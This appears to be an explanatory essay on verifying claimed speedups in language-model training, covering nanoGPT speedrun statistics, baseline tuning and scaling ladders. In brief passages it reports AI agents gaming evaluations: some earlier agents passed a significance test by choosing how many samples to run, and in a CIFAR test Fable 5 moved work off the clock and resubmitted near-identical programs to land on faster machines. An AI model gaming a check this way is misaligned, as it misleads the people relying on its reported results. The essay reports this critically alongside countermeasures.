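The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model of 124 million parameters to a validation loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight H100s. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) report that contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to under 3 within a year. They also reran the record-holding programs on their own cluster and got nearly the same times. The optimizer Muon came out of the contest, and METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that it has since been used in the large models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

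The rules in *modded nanogpt*, the contest's code repository, require a record to have enough runs to show at 1% significance that the average loss is 3.28 or lower, so one lucky run is not enough. Because the target is a fixed number, contestants need to repeat only their own recipe, not a baseline. For a given margin and spread, this takes a quarter as many runs in total as comparing two methods.

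Prime Intellect, which rents out chips and trains models, used the contest to compare AI systems as researchers. It chose the version that scores entries by the number of training steps and lets contestants change the optimizer and related settings but not the data or the architecture. It ran 153 sessions with 18 AI models. In each, an agent worked alone on eight H200 chips for up to about eight days, without internet access. The agent had the training program, a rulebook and the information that a better method existed.

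To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times on seeds it could not change. A checking program accepted the claim only if the average loss was below 3.27859, which is 0.00141 below the target of 3.28. Prime Intellect chose this margin so that a recipe with a true average loss of exactly 3.28 would pass by luck about once in a thousand attempts. In a normal distribution, about one result in a thousand falls more than 3.09 standard deviations below the mean. The standard deviation is therefore about 0.00141/3.09 = 0.00046 for an average of eight runs, and 0.00046 × √8, or about 0.0013, for a single run. The true spread may be slightly smaller, since Prime Intellect says the noise estimate it gave the agents was a little too high.

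The acceptance rule affects the score. The contest's leaderboard had accepted the tuned baseline at 3,250 steps, but the same baseline needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's test. That 40-step difference is larger than some of the improvements the agents found, such as a late discovery by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that saved 31 steps. A contestant who measured a new recipe under the looser rule and the baseline under the stricter one could report a 40-step gain without having changed anything.

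The table below applies the formula to claimed speedups, using a spread of 0.0013. It assumes a loss of 3.28 and the exponent of 0.05 that links loss to compute in Qiu and colleagues' work. With a larger exponent, the same speedup would change the loss more and take fewer runs to detect.

| Claimed speedup | Improvement in loss | Improvement in spreads | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.005 | 0.0008 | 0.6 | 51 |
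| 1.01 | 0.0016 | 1.3 | 13 |
| 1.02 | 0.0032 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1.05 | 0.0080 | 6.2 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 0.036 | 28 | 1 |

At this scale, chance is a serious problem only for small gains. A speedup of 1.25 is 28 times the spread, so if a check fails to find it, the seeds are almost certainly not the reason. But research on a mature recipe consists mostly of small gains, and ten improvements of 1% each add up to a speedup of about 1.10. Confirming them one at a time would take 260 runs, at 13 runs per method. Confirming the combined change would take only one run of each method, but would not show which of the ten had helped.

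### How the agents dealt with noise

Two results from Prime Intellect's sessions show how the number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference. The Kimi K3 model tested an optimizer called SOAP and, even after repairing a fault in the code, got a loss of 3.571, against about 3.309 for Muon. That gap is about 200 times the run-to-run spread, so one run was enough. In another session, K3 tried a mathematically cleaner version of one of Muon's steps and got a loss of 3.28895, against 3.28684 for the standard version. K3 rejected the new version. If the two runs used different seeds, a gap of that size would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The seeds were fixed, however, so both runs probably used the same one, in which case K3 had stronger evidence than that figure suggests.

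Prime Intellect found that the AI models came up with much the same ideas and differed mainly in how they ran experiments. Weaker models gave up on families of methods after one seed and discarded small gains that could not pass the test on their own. Stronger models ran borderline ideas on three seeds, and ran all eight only when their own estimate of the noise suggested it was worthwhile. They also retested old ideas after the recipe changed. Opus 5 set a record by returning to a setting it had already tuned under an earlier recipe, and K3 removed two components of a previous record once a new component had made them useless.

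In 62 of roughly 100 sessions, the agent measured the noise itself rather than trusting the rulebook's figure, and these sessions are concentrated near the top of the results. In 42, it also discovered the hardware noise, which the rulebook had deliberately omitted. Several of these agents then switched to comparing recipes on the same seed, which let them detect smaller differences with the same compute. The link between measuring noise and ranking high does not prove that one caused the other, since a more capable model may do both well.

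The number of runs was fixed at eight because some agents in previous experiments had passed the statistical test by exploiting their freedom to choose the number of samples. Someone who tests after every new run and stops at the first success gets many chances to pass by luck. Ten such tests raise a nominal false-alarm rate of 1% to between 4% and 5%. Fixing the number of runs in advance removes this advantage.

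### The search took far more compute than the check

Fable 5 achieved the best result, 2,726 steps, compared with 3,290 for the baseline and 2,600 for the latest claimed human record. Its session ran for 8.7 days on eight chips, or about 1,670 chip-hours. Prime Intellect's accompanying results page, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, apparently reports 811 experiments in that session, or about 2 chip-hours each. At that rate, eight runs to check the result would take about 16 chip-hours, or 1% of the search's compute. Retraining the baseline eight times as well would raise the total to 2%.

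Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which the ratio was more extreme. Two agents used about 14,000 H200-hours of the company's idle compute over two weeks and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. Prime Intellect's archive of the experiment, *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, contains 10,428 training runs, so each averaged about 1.3 chip-hours. The agents stopped some runs early, so a complete run takes longer than that average. Even at 2 chip-hours per run, checking the final recipe eight times would use about 0.1% as much compute as the search.

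Prime Intellect is reporting on its own experiments, and because it rents out chips, it benefits if customers believe that automated research is a good use of them. It has published the agents' traces and the test programs so others can check its results, and it acknowledges that no session produced a fundamentally new method. K3 reached 2,930 steps with Prime Intellect's own agent software and 2,974 with other software. But two sessions with the same model and software typically ended about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, so this 44-step gap is weak evidence that the company's software is better.

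### Why the best of many runs looks too good

Suppose a researcher tries ten changes, none of which has any effect, and trains a model once with each. The ten losses will still differ by chance, and the lowest will be about 1.5 standard deviations better than average. If the researcher reports only that result, it will look like a gain. The size of this apparent gain depends on the number of equally good candidates, k.

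| Candidates tried once each (k) | Expected advantage of the best, in spreads |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

In the speedrun, 1.5 spreads is a loss difference of 0.002, which would look like a speedup of about 1.01. The best of 1,000 useless changes would look like a speedup of 1.026. This can happen without any dishonesty, because the purpose of a search is to choose the best result.

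Small records found after long searches are the most likely to be due to chance. *modded nanoGPT WR*, a 2026 write-up of a student project, describes a new record of 81.2 seconds in the main speedrun, 0.6 seconds (0.7%) faster than the previous one, after dozens of failed experiments. Picking the best of dozens of single runs could easily produce a 0.7% gain by chance. The record may still be real, and the contest requires repeated runs to catch such cases, but the runs used to choose a recipe should not count again as evidence that it works.

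A checker can avoid this problem by training the final recipe again on new seeds, because the luck that helped it win the search does not carry over. The ordinary formula then applies, however long the search was. Without fresh runs, the only protection is a stricter test. For a search over 100 candidates, keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 1% means testing each candidate at 0.01%. Detecting a gain of one standard deviation would then take about 42 runs per method instead of 20.

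Selection also inflates the size of real gains. A change might improve the loss by one spread, while a lucky reported run showed two. A checker who plans for two spreads will train each method five times instead of the 20 times needed. This would usually miss the real gain, and the checker might conclude that the original claim was baseless. Planning for a smaller gain than the one reported is safer.

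Prime Intellect's fixed seeds stop an agent from picking favourable ones, but an agent that tests many versions on the same eight seeds can still settle on a recipe that suits those seeds unusually well. The effect is modest, since an average of eight runs varies by only 0.00046. It could not explain Fable 5's improvement of 564 steps, but it could matter for recipes that barely passed the test. Eight runs on new seeds would show whether a recipe's gain depends on the original seeds, and would take about 16 chip-hours per recipe.

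The comparison between AI models has a similar weakness. For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three sessions, compared them after about 24 hours and continued the most promising one. If the typical gap between two sessions is 54 steps, the standard deviation between sessions is about 48, and the best of three would be about 40 steps better than the average session. The ranking therefore reflects each model's best session. It clearly separates Fable 5 from GPT-5.5, which reached 3,234 steps, but it does not clearly separate Opus 5 (2,920) from K3 (2,930).

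Contest rules can reduce the risk by ignoring very small gains. The entry guide for a comparable contest, *record submissions*, requires a new record to beat the old one by at least 0.005 in loss, at 1% significance. If the spread there is also about 0.0013, the minimum gain is nearly four times the spread. A gain that large takes only two runs per method to detect, and luck rarely produces one even in a long search. However, the contest also turns away smaller real improvements, although several of them together could be valuable. The guide doesn't require statistical evidence for changes that only make the software run faster, since they don't change the learning itself.

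### Two hundred runs of a two-second job

Repeating a run many times takes little compute when each run is short. In the CIFAR speedrun, contestants train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled pictures, as fast as possible on a single A100 chip. In a 2026 test, Fable 5 started from a program that took 1.98 seconds and cut the time to 1.83 by training on smaller versions of the pictures at first. The testers ran the final program 200 times, which took about six minutes of training. An average of 200 runs varies 14 times less than a single run, so the 7.6% gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

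During the search, the testers' scoring program measured each version only 4 to 16 times, and the best one appeared to be 22% faster than the starting point. Most of that apparent gain came from changes that did not make training more efficient, such as moving part of the work to before the clock started. Some came from selecting the version with the best measured time, which depended partly on chance because the rented machines differed slightly in speed. In one session, Fable 5 repeatedly submitted near-identical copies of its program to try to get a fast machine, and called them "risk-free lottery tickets". For the final measurement, the testers averaged over many machines of the same class. More runs alone would not have exposed the work done off the clock, because moving it there would have shortened the measured time in every run.

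### What a single large run can show

Large-scale experiments usually have only one run per configuration, as was the case for most configurations in the study of synthetic pre-pretraining. Almost no one can afford to repeat a run that costs $1 billion.

A single pair of runs can still be informative if the gain is large compared with the spread. The measured difference has to exceed 3.3 spreads to be significant at the 1% level, and the true gain has to be about 4.5 spreads for the check to detect it 80% of the time. For a large model with a loss of 2 and the same exponent of 0.05, a speedup of 1.25 would lower the loss by about 0.022, so one pair is enough if the spread is below 0.005, which is about four times the speedrun's spread. A speedup of 1.1 would lower the loss by 0.0095 and require a spread below 0.0021.

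The checker cannot measure the spread from a single pair of runs, so they have to estimate it from smaller models, which make it practical to do the many runs a good estimate needs. After three runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true spread is 4.4 times the measured spread. After eight runs it is 1.8 times, and after twenty it is 1.4 times. A checker could train twenty copies of a small model and several copies at two or three larger sizes, see whether the spread grows or shrinks with size, and extrapolate the trend to the model size in the claim. Doing this for both methods would also show whether one varies more than the other.

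The spread among small runs could overestimate or underestimate the spread among large ones. A larger model trained on more text may average out more of the randomness, so its results would vary less. But large runs can also have sudden jumps in loss from which they recover only partly, and a handful of small runs may never show one. If one run in ten had such a jump, there would be a 43% chance of seeing none in eight trial runs. The bell curve behind the formula doesn't account for these jumps, and a single bad run could make a good method look worse than the baseline.

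A checker who has a late checkpoint, including the optimizer's state, can measure part of the spread between runs at full size. Repeating the last 5% of the run four times, with the remaining text in a different order each time, takes a fifth of the compute of a full run. The results will probably vary less than those of full runs, because the repeats share the same starting weights and the first 95% of training. But if they already vary by as much as the claimed gain, one run of each method cannot confirm the claim.

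## Why the baseline has to be retuned, and what that adds

Repeated runs protect a comparison against chance, but they cannot correct a baseline trained at poor settings. Let δ be the true gain in loss and b the amount by which poor settings raise the baseline's loss. A comparison then measures

measured difference = δ + b + chance

Running more seeds shrinks the last term but doesn't change b. A checker who copies the claimant's recipe exactly will therefore keep estimating δ + b, and each additional run will make them more confident in that wrong estimate.

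A weak baseline multiplies the speedup. If C_weak is the compute the baseline needs at its poor settings and C_best is what it needs at its best ones, then

measured speedup = (C_weak / C_best) × (C_best / C_new)

Suppose poor settings double the compute the baseline needs to reach a given loss. A new method that only matches the well-tuned baseline will then show a speedup of 2, and every rerun with the same settings will reproduce it.

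### A learning rate copied from GPT-3

This has happened with AdamW. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave a training recipe with a peak learning rate of 0.0006, and several later papers on new optimizers used that recipe for their AdamW baseline. Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate, on a model of about 130 million parameters, and AdamW trained up to twice as fast. Their slides give the better rate as 0.008, about 13 times higher. Papers on many of the new optimizers had claimed a twofold speedup over the weaker baseline.

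Wen and colleagues went back through the earlier claims to find out why their own measurements were lower.

| Optimizer | Claimed speedup | Speedup that Wen and colleagues measured | Likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2 | None of significance below 0.5 billion parameters | Low learning rate for AdamW |
| MARS | 2 | Under 1.2 | Nearly the same AdamW baseline as Sophia's |
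| Muon, as tested by Kimi's developers | 2 | At most 1.4, falling to 1.1 | AdamW learning rate of 0.0008 to 0.0009 |
| Soap | 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.3 | Small difference, perhaps due to changes that save memory |

Soap's developers had tuned their baseline separately, and their claim came closest to the later measurement. That supports the view that weak baselines caused most of the inflation. But tuning doesn't explain every case. The developers of two other optimizers, SWAN and DION, claimed speedups of 2 to 3 times from runs that used less than the Chinchilla amount of data, where Muon-like methods may have a larger advantage.

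Sophia's developers tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the training text. This made high learning rates unstable, so the best rate they could find was far below the best rate on properly shuffled data. Someone who retuned AdamW in the same software would have found the same low rate and confirmed the claim. Retuning therefore has to include checking the surrounding code, which is a reason to use an independent implementation.

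### Tuning eleven optimizers in three phases

To get a fair comparison, Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers separately. Four of the ten (Muon, Soap, Kron and Scion) are matrix-based, meaning they treat a layer's weights as one matrix when computing an update. AdamW and the rest, which include MARS, Lion and Nesterov AdamW (NAdamW), scale the update to each weight individually. The team trained models with about 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters on one, two, four or eight times the Chinchilla amount of text.

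In the first phase, the team started each optimizer near the settings in its original paper. They changed one setting at a time, trying every value on a fixed list, and kept a new value only if it lowered the final loss by more than 0.003. They cycled through the settings until a full pass brought no such improvement. They did this for six combinations of model size and data: the smallest model at all four amounts of text, and the next two sizes at the Chinchilla amount.

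Repeating this for longer runs of the larger models would have taken too much compute, so in the second phase the team retuned only the settings whose best value had shifted with model size or data. These were the learning rate for Muon, and the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and warmup (the period at the start when the learning rate rises) for AdamW. In the third phase, the team fitted a curve to the best values found so far and used it to predict settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter model. To test the predictions, they ran a full search for AdamW at that size with the Chinchilla amount of text. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best that search found.

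The appendix lists 122 AdamW runs for the six combinations in the first phase and 20 more for the test at 1.2 billion parameters. These 142 runs took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP by the 6ND formula, or about $10,400 at $3 per chip-hour and the speed assumed earlier. A final comparison of AdamW and Muon at the largest size and longest duration takes two runs of 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP each, costing about $5,800 in total. Tuning the baseline therefore used nearly twice as much compute as the final comparison.

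The true figure is higher, because the tables list the best settings and single changes to them but omit most runs from earlier passes. If the other ten optimizers each took about as many first-phase runs as AdamW, that phase took over 1,300 runs and about $35,000 of compute. The team used 128 of Google's TPU v5 lite chips, which they consider equal to about 12 H100s, so the first phase would have taken about six weeks on this hardware.

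### What remained of the claims

None of the optimizers the team tested exceeded the ceiling of 1.4 they found for Muon. The matrix-based methods typically reached about 1.3 on models of up to 520 million parameters, and the others stayed below 1.2. At 1.2 billion parameters and eight times the Chinchilla amount, Muon, Soap and NAdamW were all at about 1.1. The team based all these figures on final losses because rankings could flip late in training.

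In one search, two routine adjustments to AdamW closed almost half of its gap to Muon. For the 300-million-parameter model trained on the Chinchilla amount of data, AdamW began at a loss of 3.298. A longer warmup lowered this to 3.282, and halving the batch size lowered it to 3.263. Muon's best loss on the same model and data was 3.224, so the adjustments removed 0.035 of the gap and left 0.039. On a curve through AdamW's tuned losses, Muon's remaining advantage corresponds to a speedup of about 1.3. Compared with AdamW's starting settings, the speedup would have appeared to be 1.6, if the untuned curve has the same shape.

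The measurements at 1.2 billion parameters leave much less room for error.

| Text, in Chinchilla amounts | AdamW's final loss | Muon's final loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.905 | 2.886 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 2.836 | 2.827 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 2.787 | 2.780 | 0.007 |
| 8 | 2.752 | 2.748 | 0.004 |

Muon is ahead in all four rows, so it probably has some real advantage at this size, but how much is uncertain. In the last row, each method had a single run at predicted settings, and the team's test found that such a prediction could miss by 0.003 in loss. On a curve through the four AdamW losses, the row's difference of 0.004 corresponds to a speedup of 1.10. If better settings lowered AdamW's loss by 0.003, the speedup would be 1.02, and if they lowered Muon's by the same amount, it would be 1.19. The loss also depends on the random seed. If these runs varied as much as those in the nanoGPT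 speedrun, the difference would be about three times the spread, which is slightly too small for one pair of runs to rule out chance at the 1% level.

Poor settings for the new method can also hide a real gain. At four times the Chinchilla amount, the team tried two learning rates for Muon. It beat AdamW with 0.004, as the table shows, but did worse than AdamW with 0.008, reaching a loss of 2.793. In the shorter run at the Chinchilla amount, 0.008 had been the better rate, so a checker who tuned Muon on that run and kept the setting for the longer one would have concluded that Muon was slower than AdamW.

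The prediction that Muon would fall behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters deserves less confidence than the measured results, which show Muon's speedup shrinking as models grow to 1.2 billion parameters. At 7 billion, the fitted curves give a loss of 2.573 for Muon and 2.571 for AdamW. That gap of 0.002 is smaller than the curves' typical errors on the runs used to fit them, which were 0.005 for Muon and 0.003 for AdamW.

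### What a search adds to the bill

Suppose a baseline has eight settings, with three candidate values for each. The checker trains once at the starting settings, then tries the two other values of each setting in turn, which takes 16 runs. Changing one setting can shift the best value of another, so the checker makes a second pass of 16 runs, bringing the total to 33. Trying every combination would take 3^8, or 6,561, runs.

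For a claimed speedup of 1.25, each full-length baseline run uses 1.25C, so the search uses T = 33 × 1.25C, or about 41C. That is 18 times as much compute as the final comparison, which uses 2.25C.

| Work | Compute | 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP claim | 5 × 10^26 FLOP claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final comparison only | 2.25C | $6,500 | $2.3 billion |
| Baseline search and comparison | 43.5C | $125,000 | $45 billion |
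| Search for both methods and comparison | 76.5C | $220,000 | $80 billion |

If a claimant copied the baseline's settings from an older paper and trained each method once, producing the claim took 2.25C of compute, and checking it properly takes 19 times as much. The less care the claimant took, the larger this ratio, because the checker has to do all the tuning the claimant skipped.

Even 33 runs may be too few. The best value for a setting may lie outside the range of the three listed, in which case the lowest loss will appear at one end. *Clarifying Shampoo* (2026), a paper on a matrix-based optimizer, used a stricter procedure. It widened the range for each setting until the loss rose on both sides of the best value, then repeated the winning configuration on ten seeds. In one case the winner of the first search proved unstable in the repeats. Changing one setting at a time can also miss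 two changes that help only when made together.

A checker can save some compute by stopping failed runs once their loss has clearly stopped falling. Of the 21 AdamW runs that Wen and colleagues list for the 520-million-parameter model, five ended with a loss above 7, compared with 3.11 for the best. Tuning on shorter runs saves more. If each search run uses an eighth of the text, the 33 runs take about 5C instead of 41C, but a setting chosen this way can mislead, as Muon's learning rates show.

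Showing that a baseline is weak can take far less compute than confirming that it is strong, because the checker needs to find only one better configuration. AdamW at a learning rate of 0.008 was enough to cast doubt on a whole group of claims. If the first configuration the checker tries doesn't improve the baseline, an untried one still might. It therefore makes sense to start with the learning rate, especially if the claimant took it from a recipe for different data or a different model, and to run the full search only if the claimed gain remains.

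The size of the gap can also suggest where to look. *OPTScientist* (2026) compared RS-MR, an optimizer designed by a system of AI agents, with other optimizers on a model of 1.1 billion parameters, using the same batch size and number of steps for all of them. RS-MR's final prediction error was 0.6% lower than Muon's, but AdamW's was 12% higher than Muon's. At a similar model size, Wen and colleagues measured a difference of only 0.7% between AdamW and Muon. The runs in *OPTScientist* used about a seventh of the Chinchilla amount of text, which may favour matrix-based methods, so the large gap doesn't prove that AdamW was poorly tuned. A checker would still do well to vary AdamW's learning rate and batch size first.

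### Settings carried over from smaller models

Developers tune small models and carry the settings over to large ones, rather than run 33 trials of a $1 billion model. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, a model with a tenth of the parameters takes about a hundredth of the compute to train. The 33 baseline runs would then take 0.4C, much less than the final comparison. Carrying the settings over works only if the checker knows how each one should change with model size.

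How the learning rate should change as a model grows wider depends on the optimizer. Qiu and colleagues derived rules for this from muP, a theory of how to keep each layer learning at a steady pace as width increases. When every layer doubles in width, AdamW's learning rate should halve, while Muon's should stay the same. They argue that several large studies of Muon were wrong to use AdamW's rule or to match the typical size of AdamW's updates. They also found that, for every optimizer they tested, dividing the weight decay by the model's width works nearly as well as using the best value.

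With these rules, Soap and Shampoo matched the steady speedup of nearly 1.4 that the team measured for Muon. When the team left the settings unscaled, the speedup disappeared quickly as the models grew. So a gain that shrinks with size may come from a limit of the method, or only from badly scaled settings. Even with the rules, the best learning rate can still drift at realistic widths, and some optimizers need further modifications to prevent this.

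This is relevant to the lower figure of 1.1. Wen and colleagues predicted their settings from curves fitted to smaller runs, and checked the predictions with a full search only for AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, they tried at most two learning rates for Muon with each amount of text. A full search for Muon at this size would show whether its predicted settings were as good as AdamW's. With the Chinchilla amount of text, 20 Muon runs at this size would cost about $7,200 in total.

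### A second benchmark with a different winner

In September 2025, the same month Wen and colleagues presented their results, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) reported an equally ambitious comparison in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained 2,900 models, an average of over 260 for each of eleven methods, and used roughly 30,000 GPU-hours, or about $90,000 at $3 an hour. Their standard models had between 124 million and 720 million parameters, and they also trained a 520-million-parameter model that activates only some of its weights for each token.

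Semenov and colleagues also lacked the compute for a full search over every setting. They tuned each method at close to the Chinchilla amount of text, kept those settings for longer runs, and used what they learned on small models to narrow the search on larger ones. They retuned only the 124-million-parameter model, for a run eight times longer. A common value for one of AdamW's averaging settings did worse than a higher one, and after retuning, Soap and a version of Muon came closer to the leader.

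Both studies found that weight decay matters, that the learning rate should fall to a very low value by the end of training, and that MARS can beat AdamW. But Wen and colleagues found that Muon clearly outperformed MARS, while Semenov and colleagues ranked MARS and AdEMAMix above Muon at 720 million parameters. Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix, which keeps an extra long-running average of past updates.

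Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000. Small batches give noisier updates, and MARS and AdEMAMix average out some of that noise, so Wen and colleagues suggest that small batches favour these two optimizers. Larger batches seem to help Muon, whose lead over AdamW grew with batch size in their later tests.

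This explanation fits MARS badly. Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did poorly with their smallest batches and improved as the batches grew, coming second at 262,000 tokens. It was also one of the two leaders at 720 million parameters with batches of a million tokens, where batch size can no longer account for the difference.

The learning rates are a more likely cause there. For their larger models, Semenov and colleagues used rates of 0.001 to 0.002, which they carried over from smaller models and didn't retune for some optimizers. Wen and colleagues found that the best rates at 520 million parameters were between 0.004 and 0.008. They also tuned a separate rate for the part of the model that Muon leaves to AdamW. The name "Muon" also covers more than one method. Semenov and colleagues tested a basic version and one that applies weight decay to all the weights, and the second did much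 better.

So far this account comes mainly from one side of the disagreement, and Wen and colleagues call it the result of an initial investigation. A direct test would train Muon and MARS in the same software, with both groups' batch sizes and a range of learning rates. At 720 million parameters and 16 billion tokens, each run would cost about $144. Testing two methods at two batch sizes and four learning rates would take 16 runs and cost about $2,300, a small amount compared with what either group had already spent.

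### What counts as a fair comparison

Both groups tuned carefully and used batch sizes that were reasonable for their hardware. Semenov and colleagues appear to have worked mostly on one to eight H100s, where small batches are practical. Wen and colleagues used hardware that needs large batches to keep all its chips busy. A developer would learn most from the study that resembles their own setup.

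The settings that make a baseline strongest also depend on whether the claim is about progress per token, speed or memory use. Wen and colleagues looked for the lowest loss from one pass over a fixed amount of text. They note that developers also care about elapsed time, and larger batches use chips more efficiently even when they make less progress per token. In *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of optimizers, Ranganath (2026) warns that the best method can differ depending on which of the three is measured.

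Giving each method the same number of tuning runs favours methods with few sensitive settings. With three values per setting, one pass over Muon's learning rate takes three runs, while one over AdamW's four sensitive settings takes nine. If each method gets three runs, the checker finds the best of the three learning rates for Muon but tunes only one of AdamW's four settings. This would be a fair test of how well each method does after little tuning, but a poor test of which is better for a developer who has the compute to tune both, as anyone planning a very large run does.

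Claimants can also object that many practitioners never tune their optimizer. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) takes this position explicitly. It compares a learned optimizer, whose update rule is trained, with Adam and two older methods at fixed settings. Adam uses a learning rate of 0.001 and no weight decay in every task. The paper explains that it tests performance in deployment, where exhaustive tuning would take too much compute.

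That comparison is useful for someone training many small models on different tasks, because saving time on tuning is a benefit. The AlgoPerf competition has a track that requires one fixed set of settings for nine different tasks, as *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) explains. But the new method's defaults deserve the same scrutiny as the baseline's. If its developers chose them after many trials on similar tasks, the comparison is between a tuned method and an untuned one.

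A claim about defaults is also narrower than a claim about training speed, because it covers only whether the new method works better without tuning. A checker can test it without a search, using n(1 + s)C of compute. But a practitioner could try a few learning rates for the old optimizer before switching. For the AdamW recipe taken from GPT-3, changing only the learning rate gave the same twofold speedup that had been claimed for several new optimizers.

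## Testing the change at smaller scale

A checker can use small models to compare the two methods as well as for tuning. The checker trains models with both methods at several small sizes, which researchers call a ladder, and uses the trend to predict the result at the size in the claim.

### Fitting a curve to each method

The prediction needs a formula for how loss falls as compute rises. A common choice is

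L(C) = E + A × C^(−b)

where L is the final validation loss and C is the compute of the run. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute a developer uses because text is partly unpredictable. A and b determine how large the rest of the loss is and how quickly it falls. The simpler rule in earlier sections, with an exponent of about 0.05, has no E. Once E is subtracted, the remaining loss falls faster, and published values of b are mostly between 0.09 and 0.15.

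The procedure has four steps:

1. Train both methods to completion at three or more sizes, with the same number of tokens per weight as in the target run.
2. Fit E, A and b for each method.
3. Work out the new method's loss at the target compute, then find the compute at which the baseline's curve reaches that loss. The ratio of the two is the predicted speedup.
4. Repeat the fit on random resamples of the runs to see how much the prediction moves.

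*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) uses a similar procedure to compare AdamW with Muon and a modified Muon called MuonMD. It fits curves without E and refits them 500 times on resampled points. At a loss of 2.635, the speedup over AdamW is 1.55 for Muon (confidence interval 1.49 to 1.63) and 2.01 for MuonMD (1.94 to 2.11). That loss is within the range of the runs, so neither figure is extrapolated. Even so, Muon's interval excludes the speedups of 1.4 or less that Wen, Hall and colleagues measured. Resampling shows how much the estimated speedup depends on which of the team's runs are fitted, but it can't detect a badly tuned baseline.

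### A small difference in the exponent

If both methods have the same E, the speedup at compute C is

s(C) = (A_base / A_new)^(1/b_base) × C^(b_new/b_base − 1)

Only the last factor changes with compute. The speedup is the same at every scale if the exponents are equal, and otherwise it grows or shrinks steadily as compute increases.

In a hypothetical example, a replication tests a new method at 1/1000, 1/300 and 1/100 of the target compute. The baseline's exponent is 0.100, and the new method has a speedup of 1.3 at the smallest scale.

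| Exponent of the new method | Speedup at 1/1000 of the target | Speedup at 1/100 | Speedup at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.096 | 1.30 | 1.19 | 0.99 |
| 0.098 | 1.30 | 1.24 | 1.13 |
| 0.100 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 0.102 | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.49 |
| 0.104 | 1.30 | 1.43 | 1.71 |

A 4% difference in the exponent can wipe out the gain or more than double it, but is hard to see on the ladder itself. Suppose E is 1.8 and the smallest baseline model reaches a loss of 3.0. On the largest rung, the new method would lead by 0.025 if the exponents were equal, but by 0.016 if its exponent were 0.096. This 0.009 gap is about seven times the run-to-run spread in the nanoGPT speedrun, so chance alone is unlikely to hide it. But it is only three times the 0.003 error that Wen, Hall and colleagues found when they predicted settings instead of searching for them.

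Extrapolation also magnifies measurement errors. If the speedup measured at each rung has a standard error of 3%, a straight-line fit to the logarithms of the three speedups predicts the speedup at the target compute with a standard error of about 11%. A measured speedup of 1.3 at every rung would give a 95% range of about 1.05 to 1.6 at the target. Replacing the middle rung with one at 1/10,000 of the target compute would reduce the standard error to about 7%, because a wider range of compute determines the slope more precisely. This helps only if models that small follow the same curve as the larger ones.

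### The trouble with E

The calculation above assumes that both methods have the same, known irreducible loss, E. In practice the checker has to estimate E from models whose losses are still far above it. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, trained over 250 models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted a separate curve for each of five optimizers. Their formula contains a term for model size, a term for the amount of text, and E. The fits gave an E of 2.11 for AdamW and 1.90 for Muon. This difference probably arises because the formula's parameters trade off against one another, so very different combinations fit the same points almost equally well. AdamW's coefficient for model size, for example, came out as 4,966 with an error of 4,612. If the difference in E were real, AdamW could never reach the loss Muon eventually reaches,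 and Muon's speedup would become infinite.

To get more stable fits, Volkova and colleagues took E and the exponents from AdamW's fit and fitted only two numbers for every other optimizer, one for how efficiently it uses model size and one for how efficiently it uses text. They fitted curves with and without these shared values to models with under a billion parameters, then predicted the losses at 1.5 billion. Sharing the values reduced the squared error by more than half. But sharing the exponents assumes that an optimizer's advantage stays proportionally the same at every scale, which is often what the checker is trying to find out. The better predictions support this assumption up to 1.5 billion parameters, and the team warns against applying its efficiency figures outside the fitted range.

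The assumption about E can determine which method wins. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, compared two places to put a Transformer's normalization layers, which keep values in a steady range. In the original design, called post-norm, these layers come after each block's output is added back to its input. In pre-norm, they come before the block. The field took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm as the usual design. Pre-norm scaled better over the sizes they trained. In their extrapolations to larger sizes, post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm when each design had its own E, but pre-norm stayed ahead when both shared one E. They preferred pre-norm partly because it was easier to tune and partly because they trusted the curves most near the sizes they had trained.

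### What a ladder costs

Training both methods once on each of the three rungs, at 1/1000, 1/300 and 1/100 of the target compute, takes 1.4% of the compute of a full pair of runs, or about 3% of a single full run. For the small claim priced earlier, the ladder costs $93 instead of $6,500 for a full comparison. For the claim at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it costs about $33 million instead of $2.3 billion.

In that case, even the smallest test model would be large. With the Chinchilla-optimal amount of training text, the target model would have about 2 trillion parameters and the smallest test model about 65 billion. Each training run of the smallest model would cost about $1 million, more than most universities could pay.

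Tuning increases the compute needed. If the checker tries 33 settings for each method on every rung, as in the earlier search, the ladder uses 47% as much compute as a full-scale pair of runs. Searching only on the smallest rung and reusing those settings on the larger ones uses less than 5%, or about $110 million of compute for the largest claim.

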